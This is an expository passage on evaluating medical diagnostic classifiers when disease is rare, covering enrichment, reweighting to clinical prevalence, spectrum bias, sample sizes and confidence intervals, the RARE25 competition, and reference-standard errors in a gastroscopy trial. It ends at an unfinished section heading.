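Enrichment, which raises the share of sick people in the test set, doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, apart from sampling error. Sensitivity depends only on the sick people and specificity only on the healthy ones, while AUROC compares a random sick person with a random healthy one. Enrichment does raise PPV, F1 and AUPRC, because they depend on the ratio of sick to healthy people.

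Balancing the classes in a test set can greatly increase AUPRC while barely changing AUROC. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* (Alkhateeb, AlSaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to warn adults with type 1 diabetes that their blood sugar would fall too low within the next hour. The network used clinical data and the previous 36 hours of readings from a glucose sensor and a wristband. Blood sugar fell too low in 133 of the 3,638 hours in the test set (3.7%), and the network had an AUROC of 0.87 and an AUPRC of 0.34. On a version of the test set with equal numbers of hours with and without low blood sugar, AUROC was 0.86 and AUPRC was above 0.86.

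At one threshold, the network raised 718 alerts and caught about 77% of the events, or roughly 102 of the 133. The other 616 alerts were false, for a false-positive rate of 17.6%. With those two rates unchanged, the same network has a PPV of 14% when 3.7% of hours contain an event and 81% when half of them do.

Alkhateeb and colleagues conclude from the equal-class results that the main limitation is the scarcity of events, not the model's capacity. The comparison can't support that, because any classifier's PPV rises when testers remove most of the uneventful hours. Even the AUPRC of random scores would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.5. Events will stay scarce for the device's wearers, so only a better model or a different threshold can reduce their false alerts, which came to about four a day. Another network in the same study had a PPV of 54%, but it caught only 41% of the events.

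### Converting results to the clinic's prevalence

Testers can undo the change in proportions by giving each case a weight. If $\pi_{\text{test}}$ is the share of sick people in the test set and $\pi_{\text{clinic}}$ is their share in the clinic, the weights are:

$$w_{\text{sick}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{clinic}}}{\pi_{\text{test}}},\qquad w_{\text{healthy}}=\frac{1-\pi_{\text{clinic}}}{1-\pi_{\text{test}}}$$

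In the enriched set above, one person in six is sick, so each sick person gets a weight of 0.06 and each healthy person a weight of 1.188. The 90 true positives then count as 5.4 and the 50 false positives as 59.4. The PPV is 5.4 / 64.8, or 8.3%, the same as for the full 10,000. These weights also work for F1, net benefit and average precision.

A reader who knows only the published PPV and the make-up of the test set can convert the PPV to a new prevalence with the same odds formula used for scores. In the enriched set, the odds that a flagged person is sick are 90 to 50, or 1.8. The ratio of sick to healthy people is 1/99 in the clinic and 1/5 in the test set, so the clinic odds are 1.8 × 5/99, or 1 to 11. Converting AUPRC requires the individual scores or the whole curve.

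Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of conversion on Swedish breast-screening data in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. One dataset held every screening examination from 2017 in three regions, 867 with cancer and 40,022 without. The other held 867 examinations with cancer and 4,334 without, the latter from randomly chosen healthy women. They corrected the smaller set in two ways, by duplicating healthy examinations until the ratio matched the full set and by drawing repeated weighted samples. Both methods gave nearly the same results as the full set, from about an eighth of the examinations.

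The check used the radiologists' decisions, not a classifier's scores, but the arithmetic is the same. It mainly tested the sampling of healthy women, since both sets had the same number of cancers from the same year. Duplicating examinations also gave narrower confidence intervals than weighted sampling. The wider intervals are more trustworthy, because a copy of a healthy woman's mammogram adds no information about other women.

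Including fewer healthy people also makes the converted PPV less precise. In the enriched set of 600, each false positive represents about 20 in the full group. With only 100 healthy people, each would represent 99, so a few chance false positives could greatly change the converted PPV. Schurz and colleagues found wider intervals with one healthy woman per cancer than with five.

### Obvious cancers and clean normals

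Weighting assumes that the test set's sick people are typical of the clinic's sick people, and likewise for the healthy ones. Random sampling from the clinic's own patients makes this likely, but many collections start from an archive of confirmed diagnoses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says that the patients in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, and healthy people with no other conditions are easier to recognize as healthy, so sensitivity and specificity both come out too high, a distortion called spectrum bias.

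Chest X-rays with more than one finding are common in a clinic. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* points out that patients may have several lesions, or scars from an old inflammation that hide a new problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain disease that is easier to spot, and better images, than a screening programme would see.

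To see what this does to a converted PPV, suppose the people in the 10,000-person example differ in how hard they are to classify:

| | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, obvious disease | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Sick, subtle disease | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| Healthy, with scars or inflammation | 1,980 | 594 | 30% |
| Healthy, clean images | 7,920 | 396 | 5% |

The classifier finds 90 of the 100 sick people and flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. But testers who choose only obvious disease and clean images will measure a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. If they then convert the PPV to 1% prevalence, they will get 16%, about twice the true figure of 8.3%, even if their arithmetic is right. Most of the error comes from the choice of healthy people. Choosing only obvious disease would raise the converted PPV to 8.8%, while choosing only clean images would raise it to 15.4%.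 The choice of sick people matters more for the number of missed cases, which would appear to be 5 in 100 instead of 10.

Research on older diagnostic tests suggests that distortions of this size are plausible. It often uses the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. The ratio is 81 for the example classifier (9 × 9) and 361 in the selected test set (19 × 19), about 4.5 times as high. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplies this ratio by 4.9, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no inflation. The estimate for including patients non-consecutively was smaller and more precise, at 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which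 case-control designs overestimated performance threefold. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect accuracy, and that biases in general tend to affect sensitivity more than specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity can therefore change with prevalence in practice, even though they are fixed in the formulas. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that studies with higher prevalence tended to report higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, also found that specificity tended to be lower at higher prevalence, but found no systematic change in sensitivity. They think the mix of patients is the likely cause. Where a disease is common, such as in a specialist clinic, many of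 the people without it have symptoms or other conditions that resemble it. A classifier tested there may show lower specificity than it would in screening, whereas testing it on hand-picked normals makes its specificity look higher. A reader can't correct for either effect without knowing where the people without the disease came from.

Low sensitivity in routine use doesn't prove that earlier tests suffered from spectrum bias. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* measured a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 98% for a chest X-ray program in primary care. Harder cases could explain the misses, but so could different equipment or findings the program had never learned. To isolate the effect of case selection, researchers have to run the same classifier on differently chosen cases.

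### Measuring the effect in mammography

Schurz and colleagues evaluated three commercial mammography programs. Their case-control collection had 7,790 examinations of women with breast cancer and 38,509 of healthy women, with the healthy women sampled separately for each calendar year. They deliberately mismatched the two groups, for example by taking cancers from women over 55 and controls from women 55 or younger. For each mismatched set, they measured AUROC and found the threshold at which a program would detect as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. They then applied this threshold to the representative data.

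The table shows how much the results at that threshold differed from those at a properly chosen one. Ranges cover the three programs, and all changes are relative.

| Cancers from | Healthy women from | AUROC in the mismatched set | Cancers detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 55 | Women of 55 or younger | Too high for two programs | −0.2% to +3.8% | −0.2% to +19% |
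| Women of 55 or younger | Women over 55 | Too low | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Philips machines | GE machines | Too high | −18% to −4% | −60% to −8% |
| GE machines | Philips machines | Too low | +12% to +20% | +59% to +137% |
| Early years | Later years | Too high | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Later years | Early years | Too low | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |

The third row is the most worrying for a screening programme. All three programs perform better on images from Philips machines, so taking the cancers from Philips and the controls from GE produced an AUROC that was too high. It also led to a threshold that was too high for the full population, where the programs found up to 18% fewer cancers than expected.

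Such a mismatch can easily happen by accident when disease is rare. Testers who have too few cancer cases may collect them from ten years of archives but take the normal images from last month. Schurz and colleagues attribute the differences between years mainly to changes in machine models and software.

Leaving out a group of patients can lead to a poor choice of threshold even when it hardly changes AUROC. In one study, excluding women with the densest breasts had little effect on AUROC because there were few such women, but the threshold chosen without them raised the false-positive rate by 27% to 35% in the full data.

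The experiment shows that the choice of cases can change both a program's AUROC and its threshold. It varied age, breast density, type of cancer, year and machine, but not how visible each cancer was, so it doesn't measure the whole effect of choosing obvious cancers. The changes also differed greatly in size between the three programs, so they can't serve as correction factors for a fourth.

The study also suggests a practical way to choose test cases. Testers can define a consecutive series of cases from the clinic where they plan to use the classifier, keep every abnormal case, and draw a random sample of the normal ones from the same years and machines. Since they know what fraction of the normal cases they kept, they can weight the results back to the clinic's prevalence. If the clinic has too few abnormal cases, testers can add some from other clinics but should report those results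 separately.

### RARE25: an enriched test set scored at 1% prevalence

RARE25, the competition on early neoplasia in Barrett's oesophagus, combined enrichment with a conversion to realistic prevalence. Jaspers and colleagues gave the entrants training images from two Dutch hospitals and hid the validation and test images, which came from 12 hospitals.

| | Normal Barrett's images | Neoplasia images | Share with neoplasia |
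|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Validation | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Test | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |

Eleven teams from seven countries completed the final test. The main metric was PPV at 90% recall (sensitivity). To imitate routine surveillance, the organisers built 1,000 resampled test sets. Each contained all the normal images and about 232 neoplasia images drawn at random with replacement, a ratio of 100 to 1. A team's score was its median PPV over the 1,000 sets.

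The winner, team IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, had a PPV of 0.320 on the full test set and 0.035 on the resampled ones. At first sight the classifier seems to have collapsed, but a single false-positive rate accounts for both figures. In the full test set, 90% of the neoplasia is about 2,909 images. If these are 32% of all flagged images, the classifier flagged about 9,090 images, and 6,181 of them were normal:

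$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{6{,}181}{23{,}176}\approx 27\%$$

A resampled set has the same normal images, so there are still about 6,181 false alarms, but 90% of the neoplasia is only 209 images. The PPV is therefore 209 / 6,390, or 0.033. The reported median of 0.035 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 25%. The small difference between 0.033 and 0.035 is unsurprising, because the threshold needed to detect 90% of only 232 images varies between resampled sets.

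The classifier was therefore equally good in both tests, but the second figure is much closer to what an endoscopist would experience. At a PPV of 0.035, there are about 28 false alarms for each neoplasia image found, compared with about two on the full test set.

The same calculation shows how the other entries did. Jaspers and colleagues report that the winner's PPV on the full set was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth-ranked team's. The last two columns are based on those figures.

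| | PPV on the full test set | Normal images flagged | PPV at 100 normals per neoplasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.320 | 27% | 3.3% |
| Fifth | about 0.21 | 47% | 1.9% |
| Tenth | about 0.14 | 77% | 1.2% |
| Random scores | 0.12 | 90% | 1.0% |

The tenth-ranked classifier had to flag more than three-quarters of the normal images to find 90% of the neoplasia. Random scores would get a PPV of 0.12 on the enriched test set, and a reader who did not know this might mistake a PPV of 0.14 for a modest success.

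All eleven teams trained ordinary classifiers on labelled normal and abnormal images. IMSY averaged the predictions of 40 networks. Half were pretrained on a large collection of endoscopy images and then trained directly for a high PPV at 90% sensitivity. The other half were adapted from a large general-purpose image network. The team also recalibrated the combined scores for a ratio of 1 to 100, using the method of Godau and colleagues. This could make the scores more useful in a clinic, but it could not have helped the team win, because all three of the competition's metrics depend only on how the scores order the images. Team UT, from the University of Tokyo, came second with a single network pretrained on general photographs, so a high rank did not require a large ensemble or pretraining on endoscopy images.

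Converting to a different prevalence can change the order of classifiers on AUPRC, but not on PPV at a fixed sensitivity, where the classifier with the fewest false positives always comes first. IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full test set (0.822), but UT had the highest median AUPRC on the resampled sets (0.532). The highest-scored cases count for even more in AUPRC when prevalence is low, so UT probably did better on those and IMSY did better further down the ranking, where a threshold for 90% sensitivity lies.

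### The lesions most teams missed

Those last neoplasia images were hard to find because the lesions were so subtle. Jaspers and colleagues show five example images, ordered from very subtle to severe, and mark which teams classified each one correctly. Every team consistently detected the more advanced neoplasia. Most teams missed the very subtle early lesions, where the visible signs were faint or ambiguous, although the best entries sometimes found them. Surveillance aims to find cancer early, so these early lesions are the most important ones to detect.

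Whether a classifier meets the 90% sensitivity target therefore depends on the mix of lesions. Suppose 70% of the neoplasia images show clear lesions and a classifier finds all of them. It needs to find only two-thirds of the subtle ones to reach 90%. In a surveillance programme where half the lesions are subtle, the same classifier at the same threshold would find only 83% of the neoplasia. Resampling the images at random can't correct for this, because it preserves the original mix of subtle and clear lesions. Five examples don't show how large the problem is, and reporting sensitivity separately for subtle and clear lesions would be more informative.

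### How realistic was the RARE25 test?

Jaspers and colleagues describe the test set as sampled to reflect the low prevalence of routine surveillance, but 12% of its images show neoplasia. The realistic prevalence comes entirely from resampling, which draws 232 neoplasia images at a time. Enrichment was still sensible because 3,232 neoplasia images could cover far more kinds of lesion than the roughly 260 in a natural sample of the same total size. Weighting all 3,232 images down to the right share would give the same PPV of about 0.033 with less random variation, but resampling shows how much results would vary in a test with only 232 neoplasia images.

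The images were not a consecutive series. For some, the organisers started from lists of patients linked to pathology reports and checked each image for a visible lesion. Expert endoscopists collected others under a standard protocol. Images from experts may be clearer than those from an ordinary clinic, and all of them came from one model of endoscopy system. The resampled PPV therefore estimates the PPV in a clinic if its images were like the test images and 1% of them showed neoplasia.

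The organisers also resampled images rather than patients. A classifier that misses a lesion in one photograph will probably miss it in others, so treating photographs of the same lesion as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because every resampled set contained the same normal images. Drawing whole patients at random, both with and without neoplasia, would have dealt with both problems.

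Counting images also makes it harder to predict the burden on a clinic. Prevalence among images can differ from prevalence among patients, because a patient with neoplasia may have many normal images and several abnormal ones. If an endoscopist took 20 images of a healthy patient, a false-positive rate of 27% would produce about five false alarms on average. These false alarms would probably cluster in some patients, but a large share of healthy patients could have at least one.

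## How many abnormal cases does a test need?

A test set can be large and still contain too few abnormal cases to measure sensitivity. In the study of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, Altman held back 6,713 ECG recordings for the final test, and only 14 were positive. The system found 8 of the 14 and raised 3 false alarms. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

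| | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 6,696 of 6,699 | 99.96% | 99.87% to 99.98% |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 14 | 57% | 33% to 79% |

More normal recordings would narrow only the first interval. Altman also ran the finished system on 10,344 recordings from a third collection and confirmed that false alarms were rare. But only two of those recordings were labeled Wolff-Parkinson-White, so Altman drew no conclusion about sensitivity.

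### The interval around a sensitivity

If a classifier finds a share $\hat p$ of $n$ abnormal cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Finding 45 of 50 gives an interval of about 79% to 96%. The classifier might miss one case in five or one in twenty-five.

The table shows the interval for larger and smaller tests with the same 90% result, and how many consecutive patients would yield each number of abnormal cases on average.

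| Abnormal cases | Found | 95% interval | Patients at 1% prevalence | Patients at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 50,000 | 500,000 |

A series of 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence will contain fewer than 100 abnormal cases almost half the time. To be 95% sure of reaching 100, testers should plan for about 11,700 patients, or 117,000 at 0.1% prevalence.

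Many researchers use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 45 of 50 it gives 82% to 98%, and both limits are too high. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that it is unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If the classifier finds every case, the Wald interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The same happens with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random samples drawn with replacement from the test set. If the test set contains no missed cases, neither will any of these samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call such single-point intervals misleading.

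If a classifier misses none of $n$ abnormal cases, the rule of three puts its highest plausible miss rate at about $3/n$. With a true miss rate of $m$, the chance of missing none of the cases is $(1-m)^n$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$. Missing none of 30 cases therefore still allows a miss rate of about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 abnormal cases without a miss.

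### Planning the sample size

For years, the usual advice was to include a fixed minimum number of abnormal cases. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (the statistician Douglas Altman, not the ECG researcher) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. They recommended at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

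Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such numbers only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They ask researchers to choose an acceptable confidence interval width for AUROC, net benefit, the ratio of observed to predicted cases, and the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme. Researchers then calculate the sample size needed for each measure and use the largest.

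Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. In their example, 43% did. Estimating the AUROC reasonably precisely required 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. They then simulated many tests of a perfectly calibrated model. With 949 patients, the observed risk at a given prediction varied by about 0.05 to 0.15 between tests. With 233 patients, enough for 100 to deteriorate, it varied by 0.20 to 0.25, which could make a good model look badly calibrated.

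Whittle and colleagues add formulas for measures at a threshold. To estimate sensitivity with a 95% interval of width $W$ at prevalence $\pi$, the number of consecutive patients needed is:

$$N=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times(1-\text{sensitivity})}{(W/3.92)^2\times\pi}$$

Riley and colleagues suggest a width of 0.1 or less. The next table applies these formulas to the 10,000-person example, with their target widths for the last two rows. It leaves out the calibration slope, which depends on the full distribution of predicted risks.

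| Measure | Expected 95% interval | People needed | Sick people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 85% to 95% | 140 | 1 |
| PPV | 3% to 13% | 1,090 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 85% to 95% | 13,800 | 138 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold probability | 28 to 48 net cases per 10,000 people | 14,900 | 149 |
| Observed ÷ predicted cases | 0.90 to 1.12 | 31,600 | 316 |

The PPV row shows why a standard interval width can be a poor choice for a rare disease. An interval of 3% to 13% means 6 to 29 false alarms per case found, which is too imprecise for planning follow-up clinics. Narrowing it to a width of two percentage points would take about 27,000 people. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that the right width depends on the context.

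A test set that includes every sick person but only a sample of the healthy ones still needs 138 sick people to measure sensitivity this precisely, though a few hundred healthy people may be enough for specificity. Researchers with a fixed archive can instead use the number of cases they have to calculate how precise their estimate would be, as Riley and colleagues suggest. If an archive had 40 abnormal cases and the classifier found 36 of them, the interval for sensitivity would be about 77% to 96%. A hospital can work this out before paying for the data.

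Other measures have no such simple formula. André and colleagues built realistic simulations from 19 image classifiers on 12 tasks, drew thousands of artificial test sets from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the known true value. Across these and a similar set of image-outlining tasks, reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and how it was averaged.

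### Several images from one patient

These calculations assume independent cases, which several photographs of the same lesion are not. If each patient contributes $m$ images, and results on the same patient's images have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Fifty abnormal images from ten patients provide about as much information as 17 independent images if the classifier's results on images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. Finding 45 of the 50 then gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of about 68% to 97%. If the classifier always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the fifty images provide only as much information as ten independent images.

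Testers can correct for multiple images from the same patient only if they know which patient each image came from. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* gives Wilson intervals based on image counts, but its dataset did not link images to patients. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, and nobody can calculate by how much.

Where the data link images to patients, testers can bootstrap whole patients, including all of a patient's images each time they draw that patient. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* did this for dental X-rays. One expert detected 91.6% of 438 findings, with an interval of 88.8% to 94.1%. The Wilson interval, which ignores clustering, would be 88.6% to 93.8%, so resampling by patient made little difference there.

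It matters much more in capsule endoscopy, where the patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* (Patel and Jha, 2026) tested a method that reconsiders each frame using the patient's whole video. One of its two collections has 47,238 labelled frames from only 43 videos. Each round of testing used 25 videos, and a rare finding appeared in about seven of them.

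In that collection, the method raised average sensitivity to rare findings from 3.0% to 10.1%, compared with averaging neighbouring frames. Resampling whole videos gave an interval of 0 to 18 percentage points for this gain, so even a threefold improvement could be due to chance. Patel and Jha call their own significance testing underpowered. Only 5 of their 40 comparisons had intervals that excluded zero, all in the other collection. Those results also call for some caution, because about 2 of the 40 intervals would exclude zero by chance if the method had no effect.

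### Is the winner really better?

Comparing two classifiers takes more cases than many researchers use. Suppose two classifiers examine the same 50 cancers, and one finds 45 while the other finds 42. If they disagree on only five cancers, the first found four of those five and the second found one. Five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time, so the six-point difference in sensitivity is weak evidence that the first classifier is more sensitive.

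Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the best method typically beat the runner-up by 0.01 in accuracy. They estimated that in 86% of classification papers, the claimed winner had more than a 5% chance of being no better than the runner-up. Confirming so small a gain would take at least eight times as many images, and at 1% prevalence even 4,000 consecutive images would include only about 40 abnormal ones. Only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test, so few readers can check such claims. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) looked at 221 papers from the same conference on programs that outline organs or tumours, and found confidence intervals in just one.

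The RARE25 competition on Barrett's neoplasia had far more abnormal images, but its ranking still varied. Jaspers and colleagues counted how often each team came first in the 1,000 resampled test sets:

| Metric | Most often first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 90% sensitivity | IMSY, 60.0% | UT, 30.0% | Jmees-inc, 6.9% |
| AUROC | IMSY, 60.4% | UT, 33.5% | Jmees-inc, 3.1% |
| AUPRC | UT, 58.0% | MEDAI, 40.2% | agaldran, 1.4% |

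The 60% is how often IMSY would win a contest with about 232 neoplasia images, not the probability that it had the best classifier. With all 3,232, chance variation would be roughly a quarter as large if the images were independent, but images from the same patient are not.

IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full test set but in at most 0.4% of the resampled sets, because prevalence was lower in those sets. If chance were the cause, IMSY would have led in many of them, so chance can't explain why the leader changes with the metric.

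### Sampling error or different hospitals?

Team UT's results also changed sharply between tests. The team first used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the public images into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC averaged 0.946 and ranged from 0.934 to 0.960. On the organisers' hidden validation images, used for the leaderboard during development, the AUROC was 0.771.

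Small numbers are not the main reason the AUROC was lower in the validation set than in cross-validation. The AUROC formula that Riley and colleagues recommend gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.82 for the validation set, which had 103 neoplasia images, and about 0.93 to 0.96 for cross-validation, which had 158. The difference between the two AUROCs is almost seven times its standard error. If clustering within patients doubled that error, the difference would still be more than three times the standard error.

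The change of hospitals is a more likely cause. In cross-validation, the training and test images came from the same two hospitals, while the hidden images came from a group of 12. The team blamed differences in hospitals and imaging conditions. But some public images also had compression marks from anonymisation that the final test images lacked.

The final test makes the hospital explanation less certain. Its images came from the same group of 12 hospitals, yet UT's AUROC was within about 0.3% of the winner's 0.920. UT may have improved its network after the leaderboard result, or the validation set may have contained harder lesions. A cleaner check is to train on one hospital's images and test on another's, as Team MIRC did during development.

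Jmees-inc suspected a third cause, data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training. Its classifier had a cross-validation AUROC of 0.990 but did much worse on the leaderboard. The team warned that some images it had used for earlier training might also be in the public RARE25 collection.

### What a small study can establish

Leakage is especially dangerous in a small study, where two or three leaked cases can be a large share of the positives. One of the two ECG collections in Altman's study identified patients, so Altman kept each patient's recordings in the same part of the data. The other did not, so Altman compared all 142 positive recordings with one another and found no near-duplicates. When Altman shuffled the labels and retrained the detectors, average precision fell to 0.002–0.003, about the prevalence, as it should when there is nothing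 real to learn. Altman also fixed every choice before opening the test data and used that data only once.

Choosing the input features on all the development data and then cross-validating on the same data makes a model look better than it is. When Altman chose the features separately within each fold, average precision fell from 0.727 to 0.613 for one model and from 0.740 to 0.610 for another. These drops are larger than any difference between models that the study was designed to detect.

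The deployed system's average precision fell from 0.717 in development to 0.595 on the test set, which had 14 positives and gave an interval of 0.35 to 0.85. Altman concludes that chance or the choice of features could explain the drop. A neural network scored higher on the test data, but Altman did not switch to it because it had done worse on the development data, which had 115 positives. Altman also did not claim to beat an earlier AUROC of 0.855 for the same syndrome, which was based on eight cases.

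Even so, 14 abnormal cases are enough to reject a claim of high sensitivity. If the system's true sensitivity at its chosen threshold were 90%, it would find 8 or fewer of the 14 only about 0.15% of the time. But finding all 14 would not show that sensitivity is high, because at 95% confidence the true miss rate could still be as high as about 19%. At the same confidence level, a classifier would have to find at least 29 abnormal cases without a miss to show a sensitivity above 90%.

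Small studies can also detect large differences. Altman compared 43 positive recordings that the system found with 14 that it missed. The QRS complex is the part of the ECG trace produced as the heart's main chambers activate. Its median duration, as measured by the ECG machine, was 140 milliseconds in the recordings the system found and 103 in those it missed. This was the only one of twelve such comparisons that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It suggests that the system misses people whose extra pathway barely changes the trace, which could help later researchers decide which cases to collect.

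## What if the diagnoses used as the answer key are wrong?

The calculations so far assume that every test case has the right label. Labels usually come from a pathologist, a radiologist's report or a laboratory test, and any of these can be wrong. When a disease is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort measured sensitivity, because there are so many healthy people who could be mislabeled as having it.

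### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose the reference standard in the 10,000-person example correctly labels all 100 sick people but wrongly labels 1% of the 9,900 healthy people as diseased. The records then show 199 cases, and 99 of them are healthy people. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 sick people, so its sensitivity measured against these labels would be 100/199, or about 50%.

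In general, if the reference standard correctly labels a share $s$ of sick people and wrongly labels a share $e$ of healthy ones as diseased, then at prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{apparent sensitivity of a perfect classifier}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)e}$$

This is the PPV formula again, applied to the reference standard instead of the classifier. With $s$ at 100% and $e$ at 1%, it gives:

| Prevalence | Real cases per 10,000 | Healthy people labelled diseased | Apparent sensitivity |
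|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

At 1% prevalence, the reference standard can mislabel no more than about one healthy person in 1,900 if false cases are to stay below 5% of recorded cases.

Recording sick people as healthy does less harm to measured sensitivity than recording healthy people as sick. If the reference standard misses 10 of the 100 sick people, a perfect classifier still finds all 90 recorded cases. The 10 missed people count as false alarms, which lowers its apparent PPV to 90%.

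The example classifier, with its true sensitivity of 90%, would flag 90 of the sick people and about 10 of the 99 healthy people mislabelled as sick. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 50%, the same as the perfect classifier's.

That assumes the classifier and the reference standard make unrelated mistakes, but they may well get the same cases wrong, such as inflamed tissue that looks like early cancer. If the classifier flagged 90% of the mislabelled people, its apparent sensitivity would be 90% and its apparent PPV about 15%, roughly twice the true figure. Wrong labels can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

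### A trial with two sets of diagnoses

A trial of AI in gastroscopy shows how much the labels can matter. *Effect of a Computer-Aided Device for Detecting Gastric Neoplasms* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) randomised 29,514 patients at 24 Chinese hospitals to gastroscopy with or without the AI system ENDOANGEL-GN. The system draws a box around each suspicious lesion and warns the endoscopist about areas of the stomach not yet examined. The main outcome was the share of patients with a gastric neoplasm.

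Pathologists at each hospital made the first diagnosis, and a central panel then reviewed it. The risk ratio below is the detection rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect.

| Diagnosis by | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pathologists | 4.06% | 3.57% | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.28) | 0.03 |
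| Central review | 1.42% | 1.25% | 1.13 (0.92 to 1.38) | 0.25 |

Zhou (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Endoscopy* that the review panel downgraded to benign 804 of the 962 lesions (84%) originally diagnosed as low-grade neoplasia, the mildest kind. The panel also downgraded 7 of 50 high-grade lesions, but upgraded only 6 of 837 non-neoplastic ones. The experts did not know which patients had been examined with AI, and the pathologists among them did not know the original diagnosis.

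A local diagnosis of neoplasia stood if at least one expert pathologist agreed with it, so a single strict expert could not have caused the downgrades. Upgrading a lesion required two experts, which may help explain why upgrades were so few. The panel also reviewed non-neoplastic lesions only if they had looked suspicious through the endoscope.

The percentages imply that local pathologists diagnosed a neoplasm in about 1,126 patients, but the review panel did so in only about 394. If the panel was right, nearly two-thirds of the recorded cases were false, even though local pathologists had mislabelled only about 2.5% of the patients without a neoplasm.

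The risk ratio barely changed, from 1.14 to 1.13. The result lost statistical significance because there were far fewer confirmed cases, which widened the interval. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Its interval runs from one fewer patient with a detected neoplasm per 1,000 examined to almost five more. If AI really raised detection by 13%, a trial with these detection rates would need about 156,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing it.

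The American Gastroenterological Association nevertheless headlined its news report *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds*. Dong and colleagues also conclude that AI "did not improve the detection rate", which readers could easily take as evidence of no effect.

The local diagnoses aren't good evidence of a benefit either. By those diagnoses, the AI group had about 73 more patients with a neoplasm, but review reduced that difference by about 48. The AI may have drawn attention to harmless lesions that local pathologists then mistook for neoplasms. However, biopsy rates were almost the same in the two groups (54% and 53%), and chance could explain the reduction.

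Other trials may have the same problem. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 11 trials in which AI raised detection of neoplasms in the upper gut by 57%, and notes that most AI studies on this question had no central pathology review. Such a review might find that some of the additional neoplasms in those trials were not neoplasms.

### When only flagged patients get the definitive test

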